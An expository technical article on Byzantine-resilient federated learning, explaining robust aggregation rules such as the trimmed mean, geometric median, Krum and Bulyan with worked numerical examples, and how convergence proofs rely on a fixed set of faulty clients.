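# Byzantine-resilient federated learning when the set of faulty clients changes over time

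## Federated learning and the problem of faulty clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on the machines where it originated. These machines, called clients, may be phones, sensors or the computers of separate organisations. Each client uses its own data to compute changes to the model and uploads only those changes to a central server, which coordinates the clients and merges their changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the name and the standard method. Its intended uses included predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training text includes passwords and private messages that nobody should copy to a data centre.

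Byzantine-resilient federated learning is the study of how to train a model successfully when some clients send wrong updates, whether through breakdown or malice. The server cannot see the data behind an update, so it has to judge the update without it. Researchers have proved a good deal about how to do this, but most of the proofs assume that the set of faulty clients stays the same throughout training, while in practice faults come and go.

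### One round of training

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. Write x for that list. Each client i has a loss Fᵢ(x), which is the average error of the model on that client's data, and the aim is to make the global loss F small:

F(x) = (1/N) · (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_N(x)),

where N is the number of clients in the population. (McMahan and colleagues give clients with more data more weight. Theory about faulty clients usually weights them equally, which keeps the formulas short.) The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a step against the gradient lowers it.

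In each round of federated averaging, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the n replies it receives and uses the average as the new model for the next round. The training runs for T rounds in total.

In a simple example, the model is a single number x, the loss on a data point is half the squared distance between x and that point, and four clients have data that average 8, 9, 11 and 12. Each client's gradient is x minus the average of its data. Starting from x = 0, the four gradients are −8, −9, −11 and −12, with a mean of −10. If the server moves x by half the mean gradient in the opposite direction, x becomes 5. The next two rounds take it to 7.5 and 8.75, and it approaches 10, where the global loss is lowest.

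Here each client computed only one gradient. In full federated averaging, a client takes many small steps before it replies, because computing on a phone takes little time compared with uploading. McMahan and colleagues found that this extra local work reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent. When each client takes exactly one step on all of its data, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging the gradients, and most of the theory on faulty clients uses this simpler version.

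### How honest clients differ

Even when nothing is wrong, the replies disagree, for two unrelated reasons.

One is sampling. Going through all the data for every step is slow, so a client usually draws a few examples at random and computes the gradient on those. This stochastic gradient is right on average but off in any single draw. Gradient noise, written σ², is the average squared distance between a client's stochastic gradient and its true gradient or, in a proof, an upper limit on that average. Suppose the client whose data average 8 holds just two numbers, 5 and 11, and draws one of them. At x = 0 it reports −5 or −11, while the true gradient is −8. Both reports are off by 3, so σ² = 9.

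The other reason is that clients hold different data. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures this heterogeneity as the average squared distance of the honest clients' true gradients from their mean. G² is an upper bound on this average that holds for all model parameters. In the toy example, the true gradients −8, −9, −11 and −12 have a mean of −10. Their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so G² = 2.5.

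More computation reduces the disagreement caused by sampling noise, but not the disagreement caused by differences in clients' data. If the client with the numbers 5 and 11 averages nine independent draws instead of using one, its noise falls from 9 to 1. G² stays at 2.5, because a client whose data average 8 will report something near −8 however many draws it uses. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) also note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that larger samples do not bring clients with different data closer together.

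Both quantities matter because they make a bad update harder to detect. If a server has received honest replies ranging from −8 to −12, it has no grounds for rejecting a −7.

### Byzantine clients and the plain average

McMahan and colleagues knew that a working system would have to cope with clients that never answer or that send corrupted updates, but they did not address the problem. Later research on faulty clients took it up, using terms from distributed computing. Leslie Lamport and his co-authors had illustrated the problem of getting computers to agree when some are unreliable with a story about Byzantine generals, who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine client, or faulty client, is one that may send the server anything.

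The definition is broad because faults have many causes. Allouah and colleagues list software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious players who control part of the system. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, add stalled processes and skewed data samples. Nobody can predict everything these faults will produce, but a guarantee against the worst possible message also covers garbled ones. Theorists also tend to assume a powerful attacker. In the model of Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, faulty machines can work together, and they know all the data in the system, the server's program and its random choices. They can lie about their data but cannot alter what is stored on the machines. A real attacker is unlikely to know that much, so a proof of safety in this model also covers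 weaker attackers, and a method that fails in it may still work in practice.

The standard remedy for faulty machines in distributed computing is to have several machines run the same computation so that the correct ones can mask a failure. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this fits machine learning badly. If every machine has to process the same data, there is no point in dividing the work. If each machine works on its own data, the others cannot check that its update was computed honestly. In federated learning, the first option is unavailable because the data is private.

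The server therefore has only the numbers it receives, and taking a plain average of them offers no protection against a faulty client. In the earlier example with four clients at x = 0, suppose an attacker controls the fourth. The other three send −8, −9 and −11, which add up to −28. The attacker can make the average 100 by sending 4 × 100 + 28 = 428, since (−28 + 428)/4 = 100. The server then steps from 0 to −50 instead of moving towards 10.

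With n clients, a faulty client can make the average equal any target U by sending nU minus the sum of the other clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server combines the updates with any fixed, non-zero weights, a single faulty client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector. Giving that client a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would first have to know which client is faulty. Chen and colleagues observe that averaging a random subset of the updates does not help either if the attacker can predict which ones will be chosen.

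A server could discard the 428, but it would need a rule for deciding which values are too extreme to count. It would then be replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, a function that limits how far a minority of bad updates can pull the result. The simplest is the median, which for −8, −9, −11 and 428 is −8.5, within the range of the honest values.

### Why the faulty clients change

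The faulty set is the set of clients that are faulty in a given round, and f is the number of clients in it. A fixed faulty set is chosen before training, either deliberately or at random, and stays the same throughout. A time-varying faulty set may change from one round to the next.

Early work by Chen and colleagues let the attacker control different machines in different rounds, but their result needs clients with identically distributed data and a loss with a single, well-curved minimum. Much of the later work that dropped those conditions assumed a fixed faulty set, including the bucketing paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) wrote that the vast majority of research treated the faulty clients as fixed, and they gave several reasons why the set would change in practice.

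The set of faulty clients probably changes most often because machines fail for a while and then recover. Training a large model takes long enough for hardware trouble, unstable networks and maintenance to disable different machines at different times, especially in volunteer computing, where a project borrows many computers that it does not manage. Software updates can also suddenly change which devices are open to attack, without any attacker planning it, because an update may open a security hole on one group of devices and close one on another.

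Attackers can also change which clients they control. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can easily reprogram the devices of ordinary data owners, and a takeover can happen at any moment. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a client that sends genuine updates for part of the training and becomes faulty once an adversary captures it. The client can recover when its owner reinstalls the software.

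An attacker may also switch clients between honest and faulty behaviour on purpose, which Dorfman and colleagues mention as a way to evade detection. For example, if the server scores clients on their past behaviour, an attacker whose ten devices all misbehave in every round will see their scores drop sharply. The attacker can instead have five misbehave while the other five work honestly, and keep swapping the groups. Each device then behaves honestly half of the time, but the server still receives five bad updates in every round.

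Checking identities prevents only some changes in the faulty set. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) defend the assumption of a fixed faulty set partly on the ground that a server can register participants beforehand, so that a faulty client cannot pose as another. This is a reasonable answer to impostors, but registration does not prevent a properly registered phone from later developing a fault or being taken over by an attacker.

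Finally, clients come and go, which changes which faulty clients are present even if no device changes its behaviour. Phones are typically available only while charging on an unmetered Wi-Fi connection, and McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to take part in just a few rounds a day. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, list flat batteries and buildings that block the signal as other reasons a client may be unavailable. The server's choice of which clients to ask in each round also changes which faulty clients are present.

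Clients' availability tends to be correlated with their data, which makes their absences more harmful than random ones. McMahan and colleagues give the example of speakers of American and of British English, who plug in their phones at different hours. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be even when no client is faulty. Its example has two clients whose ideal values for x are 0 and 100, so the right compromise is 50, and each client is available with its own fixed probability. If the first answers in 90% of rounds and the second in 30%, independently, federated averaging settles on average at about 18, closer to the first client's ideal value because that client answers more often.

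Another experiment in the same paper used an image-classification task with 100 clients whose availability rose and fell in a regular cycle. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% when the swings were larger. The swings may not account for the whole drop, because in the paper's formula larger swings also lower the average availability, from 9% to 5% in the case it highlights. The two-client example doesn't have this complication, so it shows more clearly that which clients take part can by itself bias a model.

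There is little evidence about how often the set of faulty clients really changes. Dorfman and colleagues offer their reasons for expecting changes as motivation and include no failure logs or counts. Li and colleagues remark that operators of production systems usually keep faulty and malicious clients below 1% of the total, while their own experiments make about 34% of the clients faulty to show differences between methods. The case for dropping the fixed faulty set therefore rests mostly on plausibility. It is still a strong case, because a fixed set assumes that no client breaks, recovers, or comes under or leaves an attacker's control between the first round and the last.

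### Surviving each round is not enough

Training can fail even if the aggregation rule tolerates any f faulty clients among the n that report in each round, whether or not they are the same clients as before. Each round can introduce a small error that passes for ordinary disagreement among honest clients, and these errors add up over many rounds if they all point the same way. A server can expose this pattern by keeping a record of what each client has sent, but the record becomes misleading once the faults move from client to client. An attacker who chooses which clients are faulty in each round also chooses which honest clients' data remains for training.

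## The standard robust aggregation rules and what they guarantee

The best-known robust aggregation rules in federated learning date from 2017 and 2018. Some treat each model parameter separately, while others compare whole updates and discard those far from the rest.

To compare these rules, suppose seven clients each send the server one number. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The other two are faulty and each send 10, so n = 7 and f = 2. The goal is to recover the honest average, 1.02, but the plain mean of all seven numbers is 3.59.

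### The median and the trimmed mean

The median is the middle value once the server has sorted the numbers, or the mean of the two middle values when n is even. In the example it is 1.1. A real update holds one number for every parameter of the model, and the simplest extension is to take a separate median for each. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the updates and [gᵢ]ₖ for the k-th number, or coordinate, of client i's update. The k-th coordinate of the coordinate-wise median is then

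median([g₁]ₖ, [g₂]ₖ, …, [gₙ]ₖ).

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f smallest and the f largest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. If v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ … ≤ v(n) are the sorted values of one coordinate, the result for that coordinate is

(v(f+1) + v(f+2) + … + v(n−f)) / (n − 2f).

In the example, the server discards 0.7, 0.9 and both 10s, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 to get 1.17. This is a little above the honest clients' mean of 1.02 because trimming removes the two lowest honest values along with the two faulty ones.

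Both rules need n > 2f, meaning that fewer than half of the clients are faulty. Under that condition, the median of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. So does every value that survives the trimming, because the f + 1 lowest values always include an honest one, and so do the f + 1 highest. The server has to know f, or an upper limit on it, to compute the trimmed mean but not the median.

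Yin and co-authors brought both rules into Byzantine-robust training in 2018. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 methods based on these rules achieve the best possible statistical rate, up to constant factors.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as one point in space. It is the vector y that minimises the total distance to all the updates,

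‖y − g₁‖ + ‖y − g₂‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the plain mean. Without the squares, a distant update pulls no harder than a near one in the same direction, so a faulty client gains nothing by sending 1,000 instead of 10. For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.1. The tolerance condition is also the same, n > 2f.

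No formula gives the geometric median directly in higher dimensions, so servers approximate it with a series of weighted averages. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *LIBRA* that the geometric median can run under secure aggregation because it needs only averages, while rules that compare clients pairwise cannot.

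### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach is to pick the one update that agrees best with the others. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest, and found that two faulty clients working together can defeat this rule. Suppose that in the example one of them sends 11 and the other sends 60.9, a value chosen to make the mean of all seven numbers exactly 11. The update nearest the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks 11.

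Their solution, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. It ignores the most distant updates when it scores each client. The score of client i is

s(i) = the sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ nearest to gᵢ, not counting gᵢ itself,

and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. It needs n ≥ 2f + 3, so with two faulty clients seven is the smallest number that will do.

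In the example, each score covers three neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 0.9 are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, at squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, so its score is 0.09. The score is 0.11 for 1.0 and 0.14 for 1.1. Each 10 scores about 153 because its nearest neighbours after the other 10 are 1.4 and 1.1, which are far away. Krum therefore returns 0.9. More generally, at most f − 1 of a faulty update's neighbours are also faulty, so at least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours in its score are honest, and Krum can select it only if it is close to them.

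Krum throws away every update but one, which is wasteful when most clients are honest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores:

(1/m) · (the sum of gᵢ over the m clients with the smallest s(i)).

In the example, Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 5 keeps the five honest values and returns 1.02. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum and cite several experimental comparisons in which it was more robust and faster to train.

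The name covers two procedures. In the version above, the server scores every client once and keeps the best m. In the iterative version, it picks one client, removes it from the pool, scores the rest again and repeats. As Tijani and colleagues explain, Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that the iterative version is resilient if n − m > 2f + 2, but did not prove this for the single-sort version. With two faulty clients, that condition limits m to at most 3 if there are ten clients in total, and no m satisfies it if there are seven. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved that the single-sort version is resilient for any m up to n − f.

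### Bulyan

Rules that compare whole updates can miss a large change to a single parameter in a large model. Suppose a model has a million parameters and any two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of them. The distance between two honest updates is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A faulty client copies one honest update and adds 3 to a single parameter, which is 300 times the normal difference. Its update is 3 away from the one it copied and only about 10.4 away from the other honest updates, so it can easily get a good Krum score.

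Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed in 2018, adds a second filter to deal with this. It first runs Krum repeatedly to select θ = n − 2f updates. Then, for each coordinate, it takes the median of the selected updates and averages the β = θ − 2f values nearest to it. The altered parameter would get through Krum, but the second step would leave it out of the average.

This protection requires a larger honest majority. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, which leaves at least 2f + 3 updates after the first stage and at least three values to average in the second. With two faulty clients, a round needs at least eleven clients, so Bulyan cannot run on the seven-client example. Because of this requirement, Tijani and colleagues used 12 clients per round for Bulyan in their experiments and 10 for every other rule.

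### Faulty values inside the honest range

A value of 10 is easy to handle because it is far from the others. Both faulty clients could instead send 1.4, which equals the highest honest value.

| Rule | Faulty clients send 10 | Faulty clients send 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.59 | 1.13 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean (two at each end) | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Krum | 0.9 | tie between 0.9 and 1.4 |
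| Multi-Krum (m = 5) | 1.02 | 1.22 |

The median and the trimmed mean do not change, because they depend on the faulty values only through their order, and 1.4 is still the largest.

Multi-Krum does worse against the quieter attack. Its five best scores now belong to 0.9, 1.0 and the three clients that sent 1.4, two of which are faulty, so it averages those five values and leaves out 0.7 and 1.1. Krum has a tie for the best score, because the three identical values lower one another's scores. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the smallest identifier, but the attacker doesn't have to rely on the tie-break. If the faulty clients send 1.39 instead, their score falls to about 0.084 and Krum chooses a faulty update.

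The plain mean is now closer to 1.02 than the trimmed mean is. Robust rules protect against the worst case, but they can be less accurate than the plain mean when the faulty clients behave mildly.

None of these results is disastrous, since they all lie within the honest range of 0.7 to 1.4. The less the honest clients disagree, the less damage the attacker can do. If the honest values were ten times closer together and the attacker again copied the highest, every error in the right-hand column would be ten times smaller. A useful guarantee should therefore measure a rule's error relative to the spread of the honest values.

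### (f, κ)-robustness

For single numbers, one could require the result to lie between the lowest and highest honest values. The natural extension to vectors is to require the result to lie inside the convex hull of the honest updates, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* why this requirement is impractical for large models. With d parameters, no rule can guarantee it unless f < n/(d + 1). With 100 clients and just 100 parameters, no rule can guarantee it if even one client is faulty.

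The usual guarantee instead limits the distance from the honest average. Allouah and colleagues call a rule A (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of updates g₁, …, gₙ and every set S of n − f clients,

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ_S‖², with the sum over the clients i in S.

Here ḡ_S is the mean of the updates from the clients in S, and |S| = n − f is the number of those clients. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that mean. If S is the set of honest clients, the unsquared distance is the aggregation error. The right side is κ times the spread of the updates, meaning their average squared distance from ḡ_S. A smaller robustness coefficient κ (kappa) gives a tighter bound. It depends on the rule and on n and f, but not on the updates.

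The server does not know which n − f clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every possible S to keep the output close to the honest clients' mean.

In the example, the honest values have a spread of 0.0536. The trimmed mean misses the honest average by 0.147, and the square of that error is about 0.4 times the spread. For n = 7 and f = 2, Allouah and colleagues prove a coefficient κ of 6.67 for the trimmed mean, which allows an error of up to 0.60. This bound is much larger than the actual error, partly because it must hold for the worst possible list of values and partly because the proof gives a larger coefficient than necessary. The plain mean has no finite κ, because a faulty client can move it arbitrarily far without changing the honest spread.

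No rule can make κ arbitrarily small, because the same list of updates can be consistent with different sets of honest clients. Suppose five of the seven clients send 0 and two send 1. If the five zeros are the honest updates, their spread is zero, so any (f, κ)-robust rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients could also be the two that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their spread is 0.24, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, or two thirds of the spread. Generalizing this argument shows that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. When f is a small share of n, this bound is roughly f/n, which is the best possible order of κ.

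The table gives the smallest coefficients proved in the two papers. Allouah and colleagues proved those for the trimmed mean and the two medians. Bareilles and colleagues proved those for Krum and Multi-Krum, slightly improving the earlier coefficient for Krum.

| Rule | Proven κ | κ for n = 100, f = 5 | As f/n shrinks towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n−2f) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) | 0.35 | κ shrinks like f/n |
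| Median | 4 · (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 4.5 | κ tends to 4 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 4.5 | κ tends to 4 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)² · (n−f)/(n−2f) | 6.2 | κ tends to 5.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n−f | (√(n−2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n−f))² / (n−2f) | 1.9 | κ tends to 1 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n−2f) | 0.06 | shrinks like f/n |

The coefficients for Krum and Multi-Krum apply to a variant of the original score that counts one more neighbour and needs only n > 2f. For example, with the faulty clients at 10, this version of Krum returns 1.0 instead of 0.9.

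Of these rules, only the trimmed mean has a proven κ of the best possible order. For example, suppose that of 101 clients, 50 honest ones send −1, 50 honest ones send 1, and one faulty client also sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 1. The median is 1, because the faulty client has turned an even split into a majority, and Krum and the geometric median also return 1. One faulty client among 101 has therefore moved all three by the full honest spread. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and returns 1/99, or about 0.01. A better proof therefore could not remove the constant κ for the median, the geometric median or Krum.

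It is less clear whether Multi-Krum achieves the best order. Its proven coefficient levels off at 1, but the worst case that Bareilles and colleagues constructed for it, for n > 3f, gives only 4f/(n − 2f), which is of the best order. The proven coefficient is certainly loose when there are no faulty clients and m = n, because Multi-Krum is then the plain mean and makes no error, yet the formula still gives κ = 1.

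### Steps applied before a rule

If the spread among honest clients' updates limits how well a rule can do, the server can try to reduce that spread before aggregating. Two methods do this by averaging groups of updates and applying one of the rules above to the averages.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in 2022. The server randomly divides the clients into small groups called buckets, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies a robust aggregation rule to the averages. Averages of several honest clients' updates differ less than the individual updates do, which makes them easier to aggregate robustly. But one faulty client can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. With n clients, f of them faulty, and buckets of size s, the rule receives about n/s averages, up to f of which may be corrupted. A rule that needs an honest majority can therefore tolerate the faults only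 if f is less than about n/(2s).

Seven clients are too few for bucketing. Buckets of two give three pairs and one single client. The two faulty clients share a bucket with probability 1/7, and otherwise they corrupt two of the four buckets. If both send 10 and the shuffle pairs them with 0.7 and 0.9, their bucket means are 5.35 and 5.45. If the other buckets hold 1.0 with 1.1, and 1.4 alone, the median of the four means is about 3.4, compared with 1.1 without bucketing. Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing because, although the random shuffle reduces the spread on average, it weakens the worst-case guarantee.

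Their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. It replaces every update gᵢ with

yᵢ = the mean of the n − f updates nearest to gᵢ, including gᵢ itself.

In the example with the faulty values at 10, the five updates nearest to any honest value are the five honest ones, so each honest update becomes 1.02. Each faulty update becomes 4.7. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return exactly 1.02. The method works because any two groups of n − f clients share at least n − 2f members, which makes the mixed updates similar.

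Mixing does not improve every result. When the faulty clients send 1.4, it moves the median from 1.1 to 1.16, farther from the honest average, though it brings the trimmed mean slightly closer.

Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule has coefficient κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For a rule with a constant κ, such as the median, this is of the best possible order, f/n. Because of the factor of 8, the formula guarantees an improvement only when few clients are faulty, which for the median with 100 clients means at most f = 9.

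Their experiments suggest that mixing is useful well beyond that point. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using 17 clients with very different data, four of them faulty. Without faults, the network reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks reduced it most.

| Rule | On its own | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
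|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten digits. With four faulty clients out of 17, mixing raises the median's coefficient from about 8 to about 23, which weakens its guarantee, yet in the experiment mixing raised the median's accuracy from 19% to 75%. Without mixing, the trimmed mean has the best coefficient of the four methods but did much worse than the geometric median. The coefficients are upper limits for the worst possible list, and in this setting they did not predict well which method would train the better model.

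The comparison is limited because Allouah and colleagues tested their own method on a small task. They also recorded the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, which makes every method look better. Mixing did not help against every attack. Under an attack called A Little Is Enough, which hides faulty updates within the spread of honest updates, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% with mixing.

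### Which rules researchers still use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the same rules. Shi and colleagues list the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median as standard, and bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing as more advanced options for clients with different data. Cambus and colleagues name the same three basic rules along with Krum, the medoid and minimum-diameter averaging. The medoid is the update with the smallest total distance to the rest. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the mean of the n − f updates that lie closest together, and its running time grows very fast with the number of clients because the server has to search through all groups of that size.

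Tijani and colleagues keep the Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan procedures and change only how the server measures the distance between clients. The server compares short summaries of how each client's model responds to test inputs, instead of the models' full lists of parameters. They found that the new versions withstood every attack that the originals did, but they tested only clients with identically distributed data and left attackers who forge the summaries to future work.

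### What the guarantee covers

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness applies to one list of vectors from one round. It does not refer to earlier rounds or to the clients' identities, so the inequality still holds if different clients are faulty in the next round, as long as there are no more than f of them. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) use a similar single-round definition in *Phocas* and remark that the faulty clients can change between rounds. However, if a round contains more faulty clients than the rule allows for, those clients can control the rule's output, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Extending the guarantee from one round to a whole training run requires further assumptions.

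The true gradient does not appear in the definition either. The rule's output is close to the average of what the honest clients sent, and whether that average is close to the true gradient depends on who those clients are and what data they used. To connect the two, one has to assume something about the honest updates. Dorfman and colleagues do this for clients that all draw from the same data. If each honest client averages N stochastic gradients, the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the true gradient is at most

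(2σ²/N) · (κ + 1/n).

The κ term comes from the aggregation error. The 1/n term is the sampling error that the average of the honest gradients would have even if the server knew which clients were honest. Both terms shrink as N grows, but only because every client's gradient is correct on average, which is not true when clients hold different data.

Krum's original guarantee did refer to the true gradient, but it needed stronger conditions. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest updates are identically distributed and that the gradient is large compared with the noise. With seven clients, two of them faulty, the length of the true gradient must be more than about 7.3 times the root-mean-square distance between an honest update and the true gradient. This condition may hold early in training, but it must fail near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient approaches zero.

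By contrast, (f, κ)-robustness holds for any list of updates because it is a weaker guarantee. For the list 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4 again, the honest average is 1.02 if the faulty clients are two of those that sent 1.4, and 1.26 if they are the ones that sent 0.7 and 0.9. The median, 1.1, satisfies the inequality in both cases, although the two honest averages are further from each other than the median is from either.

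## Where the proofs need a fixed faulty set

A convergence proof has to combine the aggregation rule's guarantees for each of T rounds into a statement about the trained model. Most proofs can do this only if the same clients are faulty in every round.

### How a proof adds up the rounds

Allouah and colleagues give a short proof that is typical of the field. Let H be the set of honest clients and F_H the average of their losses. In round t, each honest client computes its gradient on all of its data, and the server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to everything it receives. Call the output Aₜ. The server then moves the model from xₜ₋₁ to

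xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − Aₜ/L.

The constant L measures how smooth the loss is. When the model moves by a distance r, the gradient of F_H, written ∇F_H, changes by at most L·r. The proof guarantees a model at which ∇F_H is small, but not one with the lowest loss, because the loss of a neural network can have many local minima.

Smoothness leads to an inequality for each round:

‖∇F_H(xₜ₋₁)‖² ≤ ‖Aₜ − ∇F_H(xₜ₋₁)‖² + 2L · (F_H(xₜ₋₁) − F_H(xₜ)).

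If the gradient is large, either the rule's output was far from the gradient or the round lowered the loss substantially. The clients used all of their data, so the honest average is exactly ∇F_H, and the first term on the right is the squared aggregation error, which is at most κG².

The next step is to add up the inequalities for all T rounds. The loss at the end of one round is also the loss at the start of the next, so the differences cancel in pairs and leave only F_H(x₀) − F_H(x_T). This cannot exceed F_H(x₀) − F_H*, where F_H* is the lowest value the loss can take. Dividing by T gives

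average of ‖∇F_H‖² over the rounds ≤ κG² + 2L · (F_H(x₀) − F_H*)/T.

The last term shrinks as training goes on, but κG² remains as an error floor. At the end of training, the server keeps the model from the round with the smallest output Aₜ, and the bound for that model is 4κG² + 4L · (F_H(x₀) − F_H*)/T.

The toy example with one parameter shows both parts. Three honest clients' data average 8, 9 and 11, and a fourth client sends 428 in every round. L = 1, and the server uses the median. At x = 0 the median is −8.5, as before, and the model moves to x = 8.5. The honest gradients at that point are 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. With 428 included, the median is 0, so the model stops.

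The honest clients' loss is lowest at 9.33, so the gradient stays at −0.83 and its square at 0.69. Over 100 rounds, the squared gradient averages 1.56. The floor accounts for 0.69 of this average, and starting far away accounts for the other 0.86 (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). The theorem allows a floor as high as 14.

### When the gradients are noisy

If clients draw random examples instead of using all their data, the honest average ḡₜ no longer equals the gradient. The proof then splits the error in two:

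Aₜ − ∇F_H(xₜ₋₁) = (Aₜ − ḡₜ) + (ḡₜ − ∇F_H(xₜ₋₁)).

The first bracket is the aggregation error, which the rule limits. The second is the distance from the honest average to the true gradient.

The sampling error in the second bracket is zero on average, so errors from different rounds largely cancel, and the server can shrink their effect further by taking smaller steps. The aggregation error, however, can point the same way in every round and accumulate. Smaller steps slow the resulting drift but slow useful progress just as much.

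Allouah and colleagues keep gradient noise out of the error floor by having each honest client send its worker momentum, a running average of its own past gradients. This averaging brings the honest updates closer together. In their theorem, the floor is 36κG², and the noise σ² appears only in terms that vanish as T grows.

Recent proofs have the same structure. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) applies it to clients that compress their messages to save bandwidth. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) also combines an aggregation rule that stays near the honest clients' average with the assumption that gradients are correct on average and have limited noise.

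### The four premises

A proof of this kind can use four premises about the faulty clients:

1. **One loss function.** "The loss of the honest clients" means the same function in every round. Otherwise the loss at the end of one round does not cancel against the loss at the start of the next.
2. **An unbiased honest average.** Given the current model, the expected value of the honest average is the gradient of that function.
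3. **An informative past.** What a client did earlier says something about what it is doing now. Worker momentum helps only if an honest client's running average consists of honest gradients.
4. **At most f faulty clients.** No round has more than f faulty clients among the n that report. Beyond that number, the rule's coefficient κ guarantees nothing.

Some proofs need fewer assumptions. The version with full gradients uses no history, so its proof does not require past rounds to be informative. The average of the honest clients' gradients is also exact, and therefore unbiased.

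In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues define the problem with a fixed faulty set and independent, unbiased gradients. All their clients share one loss, so the honest gradients would be unbiased whichever clients sent them.

Allouah and colleagues study clients that hold different data, and even their goal for training depends on which clients are faulty. They count training as a success if the gradient of F_H is small at the final model. If H changes from round to round, there is no single F_H to check.

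### When the adversary chooses its clients

Su and colleagues distinguish a Byzantine adversary's power to choose which clients to corrupt from its power to choose what those clients send. Proofs with a fixed faulty set usually let the adversary choose any messages for the corrupted clients, but don't let it change which clients are corrupted once training has begun. If it can change them, how much of a proof still holds depends on when it makes that choice.

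If the faulty set is chosen before training, all four premises hold, provided that every client reports in every round. The adversary can still choose the set to do as much harm as possible. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) chooses its faulty workers this way and keeps the same ones throughout its experiments. The proof shows that the model suits the honest clients, whose loss F_H can differ from the global loss F, but it doesn't cover the faulty clients' data.

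If the adversary chooses the faulty clients in each round before the clients draw their gradients, it may know the whole history, and even every client's data, but not which examples the clients will draw next. Each honest gradient is still correct on average for the client that sends it, and the honest gradients are still independent of one another. Their average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient for that round's honest clients.

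If all clients draw from the same distribution, as in the setting Dorfman and colleagues study, every honest group has the same expected loss, so a proof can still use a single loss function. If the clients' distributions differ, the expected loss changes when the honest group changes. In both cases, a client's record may date from a time when someone else controlled the client.

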